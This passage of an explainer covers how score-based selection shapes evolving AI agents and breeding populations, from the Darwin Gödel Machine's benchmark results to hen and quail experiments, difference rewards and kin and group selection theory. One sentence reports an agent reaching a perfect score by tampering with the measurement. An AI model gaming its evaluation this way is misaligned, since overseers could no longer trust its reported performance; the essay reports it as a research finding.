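Systematic studies are better evidence about particular mechanisms, though they can't be used to estimate how common loopholes are. The bloat experiments compared runs with and without selection, and Cicala and colleagues repeated their main experiments a hundred times or more. Such comparisons can also show when changing the score is not enough. Cicala and colleagues devoted a whole population to each polynomial, which gave each task 32 times as many programs as before. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Populations did much better when they were split into groups that together covered all the polynomials, with about 5% of pairings allowed between groups. Code from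 easier tasks could then spread to harder ones.

Keeping a variety of agents also helped the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code but not the language model they run on. The system starts with one agent. At each step, it chooses a parent, which edits its own code to make a child. If the child can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive and never deletes it.

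An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks that it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. After nine working children, the better agent's weight has also fallen to 0.05. The rule favors high scorers but makes it harder for any one agent to dominate.

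Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 steps on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared it with simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

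Always choosing the top scorer gave worse results than sometimes choosing others. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. One SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The comparison between versions is therefore less certain than the overall improvement.

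Part of the Polyglot gain was probably luck, since selection used at most 50 tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so more than two-thirds of the gain remained.

The improvements also carried over to other tests and to a newer language model, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score and nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks compared with the starting agent's 19.0%, but the Polyglot agent's advantage on Polyglot shrank to about one percentage point.

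These results are good evidence that selection by score can produce agents with more general skills, but they don't show that it will do so under every score. In a separate experiment with a different goal, one agent earned a perfect score by tampering with the measurement instead of solving the problem.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by using the measured productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide evolution.

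## What if an agent's score depends on its teammates?

Most of the evolved programs earned their scores alone, but many AI agents work in teams, where one member's habits affect everyone's results. Suppose five customer-service agents share a fixed number of database lookups per hour, and one looks everything up twice. It solves more cases, but its teammates run out of lookups and solve fewer. If the system scores each agent on the cases it solves, that agent's score rises and its teammates' scores fall. Breeders have the same problem with hens that share a cage.

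### Direct and indirect effects

In 1967 the geneticist B. Griffing published a model of such cases, which Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, in *Multilevel selection 1*, later extended. In a team of n agents, the performance of agent i is

Pᵢ = constant + Dᵢ + (sum of Iⱼ over the n − 1 teammates) + luck

Dᵢ is the agent's direct effect, the part of its performance that comes from its own heritable traits. (D no longer stands for gaming.) Iⱼ is the indirect effect of teammate j, the amount j's heritable traits add to the performance of each of its teammates. Iⱼ is negative if j uses up the lookups.

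An agent affects its own performance once and its teammates' performance n − 1 times, so its total heritable effect is

T = D + (n − 1)I

Average performance in the population is a constant plus the average of T. If the result the designers want is the sum of everyone's performance, T is closely related to true contribution, V, but T compares an agent with an average one, while V compares it with no agent.

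*Associative Effects*, a chapter of a genetics textbook by Walsh and Lynch, gives an example with four animals in one group and no luck:

| Animal | D | I | T | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Average performance is 20. Breeding from the two best performers lowers it to 19.5, and breeding from the two worst raises it to 20.5. Breeding from animals 2 and 4, which have the highest T, raises it the most, to 21.5. Animal 1 performs well partly because it is the only one that doesn't have animal 1 as a group mate.

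### Copying the best performers

The Price equation shows when this happens in general. Assume that copies are exact, that the system forms teams at random, and that an agent's number of copies rises linearly with its own performance.

1. Average performance changes by as much as average T, which is Cov(w, T).
2. Since w = w₀ + cP, this equals c × Cov(P, T).
3. In random teams, an agent's T is unrelated to its luck and to its teammates' indirect effects. The only part of P that varies with T is therefore the agent's own D.
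4. The covariance of D with D + (n − 1)I is

Cov(P, T) = Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, I)

The variance of I does not appear, because an agent's indirect effect is not part of its own performance. Selection on individual performance can change I only if I is correlated with D.

For a team of five with Var(D) = 1, Var(I) = 0.25 and Cov(D, I) = −0.4, the formula gives 1 + 4 × (−0.4) = −0.6, so copying the best performers lowers average performance. With the same variances and covariance, a team of three would give +0.2.

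Larger teams don't always make the problem worse, because an agent's indirect effect on each teammate may shrink as the team grows. *Associative Effects* contrasts an animal that eats 500 grams of a shared food supply, however many others share it, with a tree that harms every plant it shades. An agent that uses up shared lookups is like the animal, and one that corrupts a file that everyone reads is more like the tree.

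The sign of the covariance varies between traits. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, collected estimates of the correlation between direct and indirect effects in farm animals and other species, and found no systematic pattern. For survival in crossbred hens, the correlation was between −0.83 and −0.37, which suggests that hens that lived longer tended to shorten their cage mates' lives. For bite marks in mink it was +0.90, and for several traits in pigs it was close to zero. They predicted that selecting the longest-lived hens from cages of unrelated birds would shorten average survival by 8.1 days in the crossbred population, but lengthen it by 9.7 days in a purebred one.

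In a contest with one winner and one loser, the correlation is exactly −1. Anything that raises one contestant's chance of winning lowers its opponent's by the same amount, so T is the same for everyone. Selection can make all the contestants stronger, but the average share of wins stays at one half. If agents are scored only by matches against one another, the average score therefore can't show whether they are improving.

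### Selecting whole groups

A designer can instead score every agent by its team's total. That total contains everything the agent does for itself and for others, so its covariance with T, in random teams, is

Var(T) = Var(D) + 2(n − 1)Cov(D, I) + (n − 1)²Var(I)

In the example, this is 1 − 3.2 + 4 = 1.8. A variance cannot be negative, so selection on team totals never lowers average performance in this model, except by chance.

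The two covariances, −0.6 and +1.8, exaggerate the advantage of team totals, because a total also includes the effects and luck of four other agents. Suppose that luck adds 2 to the variance of each agent's performance. The standard deviation is then 2 for individual performance and 4.36 for the team total. By the formula for truncation selection with normally distributed values, copying the top 20% (a selection intensity of 1.40) lowers average performance by 0.42 if the system ranks individuals and raises it by 0.58 if it ranks teams.

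If agents don't affect one another, selecting them by team total only adds noise. *Associative Effects* shows that selecting random groups of n agents then produces 1/√n of the improvement from selecting individuals, which is about 45% for groups of five and 20% for groups of 25.

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, which eat one another's young. He started 48 populations of 16 beetles each and counted the beetles after 37 days. To select for large populations, he took sets of 16 founders from the largest population until it ran out, then from the second largest, and so on until he had 48 new populations. In a control line, the founders came from populations chosen at random. The selected populations grew significantly larger than the controls, and their beetles were less cannibalistic. Wade also selected for small populations in another line.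 After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, populations averaged 178 beetles in the line selected for large size and 20 in the one selected for small size.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the best-known experiment on livestock. Crowded hens peck one another, sometimes to death. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together in a cage of nine and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mainly because more hens survived. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

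Muir had no unselected line in crowded cages during those generations, so better conditions could explain part of the change. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later test that included unselected hens. It compared three lines from the same commercial stock in cages of twelve, without beak trimming. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of a third line from the company's own breeding program, which had selected hens for their output in single-bird cages for about twenty more years.

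When hens lived alone, the company's line laid the most eggs. Testing hens in single-bird cages measures only direct effects, as does a benchmark that tests AI agents one at a time. If the agents that perform best alone lower their teammates' scores, selecting on such a benchmark could make teams worse.

### Teams of relatives

Muir's cages held half sisters or closer relatives, which matters because relatives share indirect effects. If an aggressive hen lives with aggressive sisters, their aggression lowers her own output too. Let r be the relatedness of teammates, which is 0 for random teams and 1 for teams of exact copies. Selection on individual performance then depends on

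Cov(P, T) = r × Var(T) + (1 − r) × [Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, I)]

In the example, this is 1.8r − 0.6(1 − r), which is zero when r is one quarter and positive when r is larger. With exact copies (r = 1), it is 1.8, the same as for selection on team totals.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports a direct test of the effect of relatedness. Japanese quail are aggressive and sometimes cannibalistic. The researchers kept quail in cages of 16 and selected for body weight at 43 days, counting a bird that died earlier as weighing zero. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two did. The researchers used the same statistical method to rank individual birds in both lines.

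Over 17 selection steps, each about a fifth of a generation, weight increased by 1.30 grams per step in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. The standard errors were 0.31 and 0.40, so the gain in the mixed cages is not clearly different from zero. Mortality in the later steps was 6.6% in family cages and 8.5% in mixed ones. A batch of bad feed reduced weights in both lines partway through, but this doesn't explain the difference between them.

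The ranking method ignored indirect effects and used data from a bird's relatives to improve the estimate for that bird. In family cages, those relatives were also its cage mates, so their weights counted toward its rank. The family cages therefore combined relatedness with a small amount of group selection.

Developers of AI agents can go further than sire families by testing each agent in a team of its own copies. Plant breeders already do this when they grow plots of a single variety. *Associative Effects* cites a 1963 barley experiment in which the varieties that did badly in mixed plots had the highest yields when grown alone, and those that did well in mixed plots yielded less. The method is less suitable for agents if a task needs different specialists, because five copies of a good code reviewer may not write any code.

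### Weighing own and teammates' performance

Griffing also proposed an index that includes both individual and group performance. In a later form, it is

index = own performance + g × (sum of teammates' performance)

A weight of g = 0 gives individual selection, and g = 1 gives selection on team totals. In the five-agent example with random teams, the covariance between the index and T is −0.6 + 2.4g, so the index improves performance only if g is more than 0.25. The next table shows the change in average performance from copying the top 20%:

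| Score | Change |
|---|---|
| Own performance (g = 0) | −0.42 |
| g = 0.25 | 0 |
| g = 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Team total (g = 1) | +0.58 |
| Teammates' performance only | +0.86 |
| Best possible index | +0.94 |

The best possible index subtracts 0.92 points for every point of the agent's own performance. In this example, high performers tend to harm their teammates, so an agent that does badly while its teammates do well probably has a high T. A designer should hesitate to use this index, because an agent could raise its score by deliberately doing less. A weight of g = 1 gives up some of the improvement but never rewards an agent for lowering the team's total.

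Here too, the variances needed for the best weights are hard to estimate. For quail in cages of 16, an early analysis put Var(D) at 33.7 and Cov(D, I) at −5.5, so the value for individual selection was 33.7 + 15 × (−5.5) = −48.8. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel later corrected for conditions that cage mates share, which changed the estimates to 24.6 and −1.2 and the value to +6.6. The early analysis predicted that individual selection would make quail lighter. The corrected analysis predicted almost no change, which is closer to what happened in the mixed cages.

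In an earlier experiment on quail, Muir estimated each bird's D and I separately and selected on the estimated T. Weight rose by 0.52 grams per step, less than with the simpler method in family cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney think errors in the estimated variances were the most likely reason.

A similar experiment on pigs also had mixed results. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect Genetic Effects and Housing Conditions in Relation to Aggressive Behaviour*, studied 480 pigs whose parents had high or low estimated indirect effects on growth but similar direct effects. In pens of six, the two groups should have differed in growth by 18 grams a day. Pigs from the high group did less one-sided biting, but they fought as often as the others and had as many skin lesions. Ellen and colleagues report that the groups grew equally fast. They suggest that the parents may have differed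 too little, or that steps to protect the pigs from harmful biting may have reduced its effect on growth.

### Difference rewards

The index uses teammates' results to infer an agent's indirect effect. Another approach is to use true contribution itself as the reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked how to reward the members of a large system so that, by pursuing their own rewards, they also produce a good overall result. One of their answers is now usually called a difference reward:

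difference reward = team's result − team's result without the agent

They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

The agent cannot change the second term, so if it changes its behavior while the others stay the same, its reward and the team's result rise or fall by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that this holds for any reward equal to the team's result minus a quantity the agent cannot affect. It also holds if every agent receives the team's full result, but then each agent's reward mostly reflects what the others did.

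Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared three rewards in a simulation of 168 agents that each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors. The agents learn from experience which nights pay best. In typical results after 2,000 weeks, the system's total reward per week was:

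| Each agent's reward | Total for the week |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole week's total | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

With difference rewards, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh, which is the best possible arrangement. An agent that moved from the crowded night to one of the others would lower the value of the night it joined from 2.21 to 2.18, so its difference reward would be −0.03. Staying on the crowded night earns about zero. With equal shares, the same move would earn it 2.18 / 7 = 0.31, so agents keep moving until every night is overcrowded. The shares add up to the week's total, but agents can still increase their own shares at the others' expense.

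Agents that received the whole week's total also found the best arrangement eventually, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards. They also needed information about all seven nights, whereas an agent can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night.

### What difference rewards cost

The bar's agents compared their own rewards for different choices, but selection compares different agents, often from different teams. In the breeding model, removing an agent takes away its own performance and its effects on its teammates, so its difference reward is P + (n − 1)I. This is the sum of T, a constant, the help the agent got from its teammates, and its own luck. In random teams, the difference reward has the same covariance with T as the team total does, 1.8, but is less noisy because the teammates' direct effects cancel out.

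This advantage can disappear if the teammates' luck doesn't cancel out as well. With a formula for the team's result, as in the bar problem, a designer can calculate the second term exactly. With language models, the system usually has to run the team again without the agent, and the others may do better or worse on the second run by chance. The next table continues the five-agent example, again copying the top 20%:

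| Score | Team runs per agent tested | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Team total, one run | 0.2 | +0.58 |
| Difference reward, same luck in both runs | 1.2 | +1.15 |
| Difference reward, new luck in the second run | 1.2 | +0.55 |
| Average total over six random teams | 1.2 | +1.17 |
| Average performance in a team of its own copies | 1 | +1.70 |

Scoring five agents by difference rewards takes six runs, one with the whole team and five that each leave out one agent. If luck changes between runs, this works slightly worse than scoring them by the team total. Using the same six runs to try agents in different random teams works about as well as difference rewards do when luck is the same in every run. Teams of copies do best, but only because in the model agents' effects add up and no team needs a specialist.

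Assigning credit to individual messages takes more computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that when this is done by rerunning the team, the computation required grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that avoids some of the waste by returning to the point just before a message, sampling alternative messages from the same agent, and running each version to the end. If the record up to that point contains everything that affects what happens next, the comparison is correct on average, though each estimate can still be noisy. Using a separate model to predict the outcomes could avoid the reruns, but its predictions may be biased.

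Experiments on small teams of language models have found modest benefits from difference rewards. These systems use the rewards to train agents rather than to choose which ones to copy, but they have to divide credit in the same way. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested the rewards on pairs of agents that solve math problems, where one agent thinks and the other answers. Giving each agent individual credit often improved the pair's results, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

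*COSAC* (2026) tested teams of four small models that answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, individual credit produced a final team reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a shared-reward method. When the reward depended on each agent being correct, the shared-reward method scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. The test used only ten questions, so it is weak evidence about larger tasks.

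Even an exact difference reward depends on who else is on the team. Agents that can replace each other, such as identical clones, may get zero. If five agents are all essential to a job worth 10, each gets 10. A weak agent in an essential role can therefore outscore a strong agent that has a backup. If the system copies the weak agent because of its score, the copies inherit its traits but not necessarily its role.

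One remedy is to replace the agent with a standard substitute instead of leaving its place empty, so that the score measures how well the agent fills the role. Another is to rotate agents through different roles and teams. *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a related practice in evolutionary algorithms, which test each individual against several others from the population because it may do well against one and badly against another. An individual's average score is reliable only if those others are varied enough, and copying the winners tends to make them more alike.

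## When does selection between groups favor cooperation?

A breeder who selects hens by the cage decides which birds live together and which cages of birds breed. In nature nobody makes these decisions, and biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether selection between groups can still spread a trait that helps the group but harms the individual. The same question applies to populations of AI agents. Some agents might write notes that the whole team can use, while others only read them. Those that only read save time and may be copied more, even if teams without note-writers do badly.

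### Restraint for the good of the group

In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals hold back from breeding when their population is crowded, and that many social displays exist to show them how crowded it is. A population that restrained itself would keep its food supply, while one that bred as fast as it could would starve. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who thought this was wrong, told Web of Stories that Wynne-Edwards deserved credit for recognizing it as a group selection argument. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series of essays sympathetic to the idea, adds that Wynne-Edwards knew less prudent animals might have an advantage within a group but thought selection between groups easily outweighed it.

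Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, imagined mice that live in haystacks, each founded by a single fertilized female. Haystacks of docile mice produce more mice than haystacks of aggressive ones. The female and her mate have four copies of the gene between them, and if even one is the aggressive kind, it completely replaces the docile kind before the mice leave. If half of all copies are docile and mice mate at random, only one haystack in 16 starts without an aggressive copy. Each of those haystacks would have to produce 15 times as many mice as each of the others just to keep the docile gene at 50%.

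Prosocial World objects that this assumption makes docility as disadvantageous as possible within a haystack. With a smaller disadvantage, some docile mice would survive in mixed haystacks, and the docile haystacks would not need to be so much more productive. The model shows that group selection can fail, but its pessimistic conclusion depends heavily on this one assumption.

George Williams made a more general objection in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. A trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. An earthworm's gut improves the soil, for example, but the gut evolved because it feeds the worm. Similarly, an agent may keep a log to recover from its own crashes, and its teammates may happen to find the log useful. Williams argued that biologists should not explain a trait by its benefit to the group if its benefit to individuals is enough to explain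 it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who led a revival of group selection theory, disagree with Williams about how important group selection is but accept this distinction. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), they call it Williams' Principle: a trait is an adaptation for the good of groups only if selection between groups produced it. They add that if selfishness takes over despite group selection, selfishness is not a group adaptation.

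### Two groups of ten

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. Every agent leaves 1 copy plus 2 times its group's share of cooperators. A cooperator then loses 0.5 copies because of the time it spends helping. (The numbers of copies are averages, so they can be fractions.)

| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
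| Copies per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |
| Copies per non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Total copies | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Cooperators afterwards | 76.4% | 13.8% | 53.1% |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster and supplies 22 of the 35 new agents. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The result depends on how the cooperators are distributed. With five cooperators in each group, both groups grow equally fast. A cooperator then leaves 1.5 copies and a non-cooperator leaves 2, so the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 42.9%.

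### The Price equation at two levels

Price's 1972 equation for nested groups separates the faster growth of the more cooperative group from the losses inside each one. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for any other agent, and let w be relative fitness, as before. Z and W are the averages of z and w in a group. For groups of equal size, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Apply the Price equation to the groups, as if each were one individual. The change in mean z is Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ), where ΔZ is the change in a group's share of cooperators.
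2. Apply the equation again inside each group. There, WΔZ is the covariance of w and z among the members, plus the average of wΔz.
3. Substitute the second equation into the first.

The result is

change in mean z = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov within groups(w, z)) + E(wΔz)

The first term is between-group selection, the second is within-group selection, and the third is zero if copies are exact. Larger groups get more weight in the averages. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) describes the method as inserting the Price equation into itself, and uses it to treat learning within an animal as a second level of selection, below selection among animals.

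In the example, the average agent leaves 1.75 copies, so W is 2.2 / 1.75 = 1.257 in the first group and 1.3 / 1.75 = 0.743 in the second. These values differ from 1 by 0.257 in either direction, and the groups' shares of cooperators differ from 0.5 by 0.3. The between-group term is therefore 0.257 × 0.3 = +0.077.

Within each group, cooperating lowers relative fitness by 0.5 / 1.75 = 0.286, and the variance of z is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.286 × 0.16 = −0.046. Adding the between-group term gives +0.031, which is the rise from 50% to 53.1%. If each group instead had five cooperators, the between-group term would be zero and the within-group term would be −0.071.

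### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 W. D. Hamilton approached the same problem without mentioning groups. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favors a costly helpful behavior if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Both b and c count offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half and first cousins one eighth. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, repeat an earlier joke by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who supposedly offered to die for two brothers or eight cousins.

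The rule can apply to AI agents even though they have no siblings in the ordinary sense. Birch and Okasha explain that relatedness, r, now covers any relevant genetic similarity between helper and recipient, whatever caused it. For agents, r measures how much more likely a cooperator is than a non-cooperator to have cooperative partners. In the example, eight of the ten cooperators are in a group that is 80% cooperative and two are in a group that is 20% cooperative, so a cooperator's group is 68% cooperative on average. The average for non-cooperators is 32%, so r is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

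The benefit b is 2 and the cost is 0.5. Cooperation spreads because rb is 0.72, which is greater than the cost. The difference, 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, is how many more copies the average cooperator leaves than the average non-cooperator (1.86 compared with 1.64). Multiplying it by the variance of z, 0.25, and dividing by the average number of copies, 1.75, gives +0.031 again. Cooperation neither spreads nor declines when r is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. With five cooperators in each group, r is zero.

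This version of r counts an agent as one of its own partners, because a cooperator benefits from its own contribution. If we count only the other nine members, as in the formula for teams of relatives, r is 0.29, the benefit is 1.8 and the net cost is 0.3, so the cooperators' advantage is still 0.22.

Random groups of n agents in a large population have an average r of 1/n when agents count as their own partners. This is 0.1 for groups of ten, which is too low for cooperation to spread, and 0.33 for groups of three, which is high enough. In groups of three, however, each cooperator gets back 0.67 copies from its own contribution, more than the 0.5 it gives up. Biologists call this weak altruism, meaning that the helper gains, but less than its partners do.

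### What to count

Biologists use the term neighbor-modulated fitness for the average number of copies that cooperators or non-cooperators leave. Hamilton also proposed inclusive fitness, which credits each individual with the effects it causes rather than the help it receives. In the example, a cooperator gives up 0.5 copies and adds 2 to its group. Weighting those 2 copies by relatedness gives 0.72, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.22, as before. Also counting the help that cooperators get from other cooperators would wrongly give 0.94.

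Biologists still disagree about which offspring to leave out when calculating inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions imagined pairs of animals in which either member can have two offspring, but only if the other helps instead of breeding. Under their reading of inclusive fitness, the breeder gets no credit for the two offspring because they depend on help, while the helper gets 2r, where r is the relatedness between the two animals. Helping would then always seem better than breeding. They proposed a measure called folk inclusive fitness, which adds back the offspring an individual has because of help.

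Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton's definition removes only help that differs from the population average. If every breeder depends on a helper, the offspring raised with that help still count toward the breeder's fitness. They also argue that folk inclusive fitness does not by itself predict the direction of selection, and that its apparent successes come from two errors that cancel out.

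### When the groups last

The calculation for the two groups covers one round. If the groups never mix and the same rule applies each time, cooperation rises from 53.1% to 56.4% and then 57.8%, but drops to 56.6% in the fourth round and eventually approaches zero. The decline occurs because the first group soon makes up most of the population, and the share of cooperators within it falls every round.

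Shuffling the agents into random groups of ten after the first round would be worse, because relatedness would immediately fall to about 0.1. Cooperation stays common only if something keeps creating groups that differ enough. The simplest way is to found each new group from one agent's copies. Every group then consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of non-cooperators, so relatedness is 1 and selection within groups has no variation to act on until a copy changes. The groups in Maynard Smith's haystacks also started from single families, so the mice in each group were relatives.

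### Are the two accounts equivalent?

In the 1960s most biologists saw kin selection, Maynard Smith's name for Hamilton's theory, as a rival to group selection. Hamilton changed his mind after reading Price, and he used the two-level equation in a 1975 essay. Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man*, named after that essay, reports that he thought Price's method simpler and more general than his own earlier derivations. Prosocial World (2022) suggests that Hamilton had overlooked group selection because his original formulation did not show what happened within each group. The two-level equation shows explicitly that altruists are at a disadvantage within their group.

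Many biologists now regard kin selection and group selection as two ways of dividing up the same evolutionary change. Sober and Wilson agree that altruism has the higher inclusive fitness exactly when between-group selection is stronger than within-group selection. West, Griffin and Gardner wrote in 2008 that the two theories are "just different ways of doing the math", but argued that kin selection is easier to use and test, and that talk of group selection causes confusion and wasted effort.

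Birch and Okasha are skeptical that either approach is inherently better when the two are so similar. They do note that the two-level equation cannot handle overlapping groups. An agent that works in three teams at once doesn't belong to a single group, but we can still calculate how cooperative its partners are.

People who agree on the mathematics, and so predict that the same trait will spread, still disagree about how to describe what selection has produced. Suppose every group is either all altruists or all selfish individuals, and altruism takes over. Sober and Wilson call the result a group adaptation and not an individual one, because there was no variation within groups. Gardner and Grafen call it an individual adaptation as well, because each individual behaves as if to maximize its inclusive fitness. Sober and Wilson object that a label that always applies hides the conflict between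 what is good for the individual and what is good for the group.

### The 2010 dispute

*The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson, 2010) attacked inclusive fitness theory. Eusocial species, such as ants, have workers that mostly do not breed, and relatedness was the standard explanation. The paper argued that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds" and that ordinary models of selection could explain these workers without it. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that inclusive fitness theory was like an epicycle, one of the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to describe the motion of the planets.

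The response was mostly hostile. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) describes several critical replies, including one with 137 signatories. Many biologists relied on the theory, but that doesn't settle the mathematical question. Gardner and colleagues called the claim that Hamilton's rule almost never holds "simply incorrect". Birch and Okasha conclude that both sides were right, because each meant something different by b and c.

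The special version of the rule, which Nowak and colleagues had in mind, uses fixed payoffs for b and c, so it can fail when the effects of cooperation are not additive. Suppose agents work in pairs with a relatedness of 0.25. Cooperating costs an agent 0.5 copies and gives its partner 1. If both cooperate, each also gets an extra 0.5, perhaps because they can finish a job only together. The special version predicts that cooperation will always decline, because 0.25 × 1 is less than 0.5. But cooperation declines only when fewer than a third of agents cooperate. Above that, cooperators are paired with each other often enough for the extra payoff to make cooperation spread.

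In the general version, b and c are slopes from a straight-line fit of fitness to an agent's own behavior and its partner's. The fitted values for this example are:

| Agents cooperating | Fitted cost | Fitted benefit | r × benefit | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.34 | 1.16 | 0.29 | Falls |
| 60% | 0.22 | 1.28 | 0.32 | Rises |

This version always gets the direction right. But the fitted cost falls from 0.34 to 0.22 even though the payoffs are the same, so neither figure is the actual cost of cooperating. As *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* points out, the fit also describes only a change that is already known. Birch and Okasha add that in some models, raising relatedness also raises the fitted cost relative to the benefit and makes cooperation less likely to evolve. They still think the general version can help show what different models have in common. Theorists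 most often use a third, approximate version, which allows for interactions like the one above but requires selection to be weak.

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* instead keeps the payoffs fixed and adds a term for the interaction. In this example, the condition becomes

0.25 × 1 + r₂ × 0.5 > 0.5

where r₂ is a second kind of relatedness, equal to 0.25 plus 0.75 times the share of cooperators. The left side is 0.45 when 20% cooperate and 0.60 when 60% do. A referee's comment on the paper traces both approaches to the biologist David Queller, who added terms in 1985 and redefined b and c in 1992. For forecasting what a population of agents will do next, the version with extra terms is more useful because its payoffs stay constant. It does require knowing how the payoffs work.

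The same ambiguity explains much of the dispute over equivalence. Van Veelen and colleagues argued in 2009 and 2012 that kin selection and group selection are not equivalent and that group selection is more general. Birch and Okasha replied that this holds for the special version of Hamilton's rule but not for the general one, which always agrees with the two-level Price equation.

The biological dispute about insects continued after the mathematical one ended. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, argued that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights about eusociality. Nowak and Allen (2015) accused them of distorting the 2010 paper and modeling irrelevant phenomena. According to Queller and colleagues, the defense of the 2010 paper was now that relatedness matters, but that when it is high and constant, other factors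 determine which species become eusocial. They considered this obvious from Hamilton's rule. In the two-group example, raising the cost from 0.5 to 0.8 while keeping relatedness at 0.36 would stop cooperation from spreading.

### Contextual analysis

Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth brought into evolutionary biology in 1987, is an alternative to Price's way of separating the levels of selection. It regresses an agent's fitness on both the agent's own trait and its group's average. The coefficient on the group average measures group selection, and the one on the agent's own trait measures individual selection. For the two groups of ten, the coefficients are +2 and −0.5 respectively, the same as the effects in the payoff rule.

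The two methods always give the same total change but often divide it differently. The next table adds two variations. In the first, each group has fast and slow agents in the same proportions as the original mix, and the agents do not affect one another. Fast agents leave two copies and slow ones leave one. In the second, the cooperators and payoffs are the same as in the original example, but the system scales each group back to ten agents after copying.

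| Case | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +0.077 | −0.046 | +0.103 | −0.071 |
| Agents do not affect one another | +0.060 | +0.107 | 0 | +0.167 |
| Every group ends with ten agents | 0 | −0.049 | +0.028 | −0.076 |

Some rows do not quite agree because of rounding. In the original example, the contextual figures match the two sides of Hamilton's rule. One column shows the benefit from partners, and the other shows the helper's cost.

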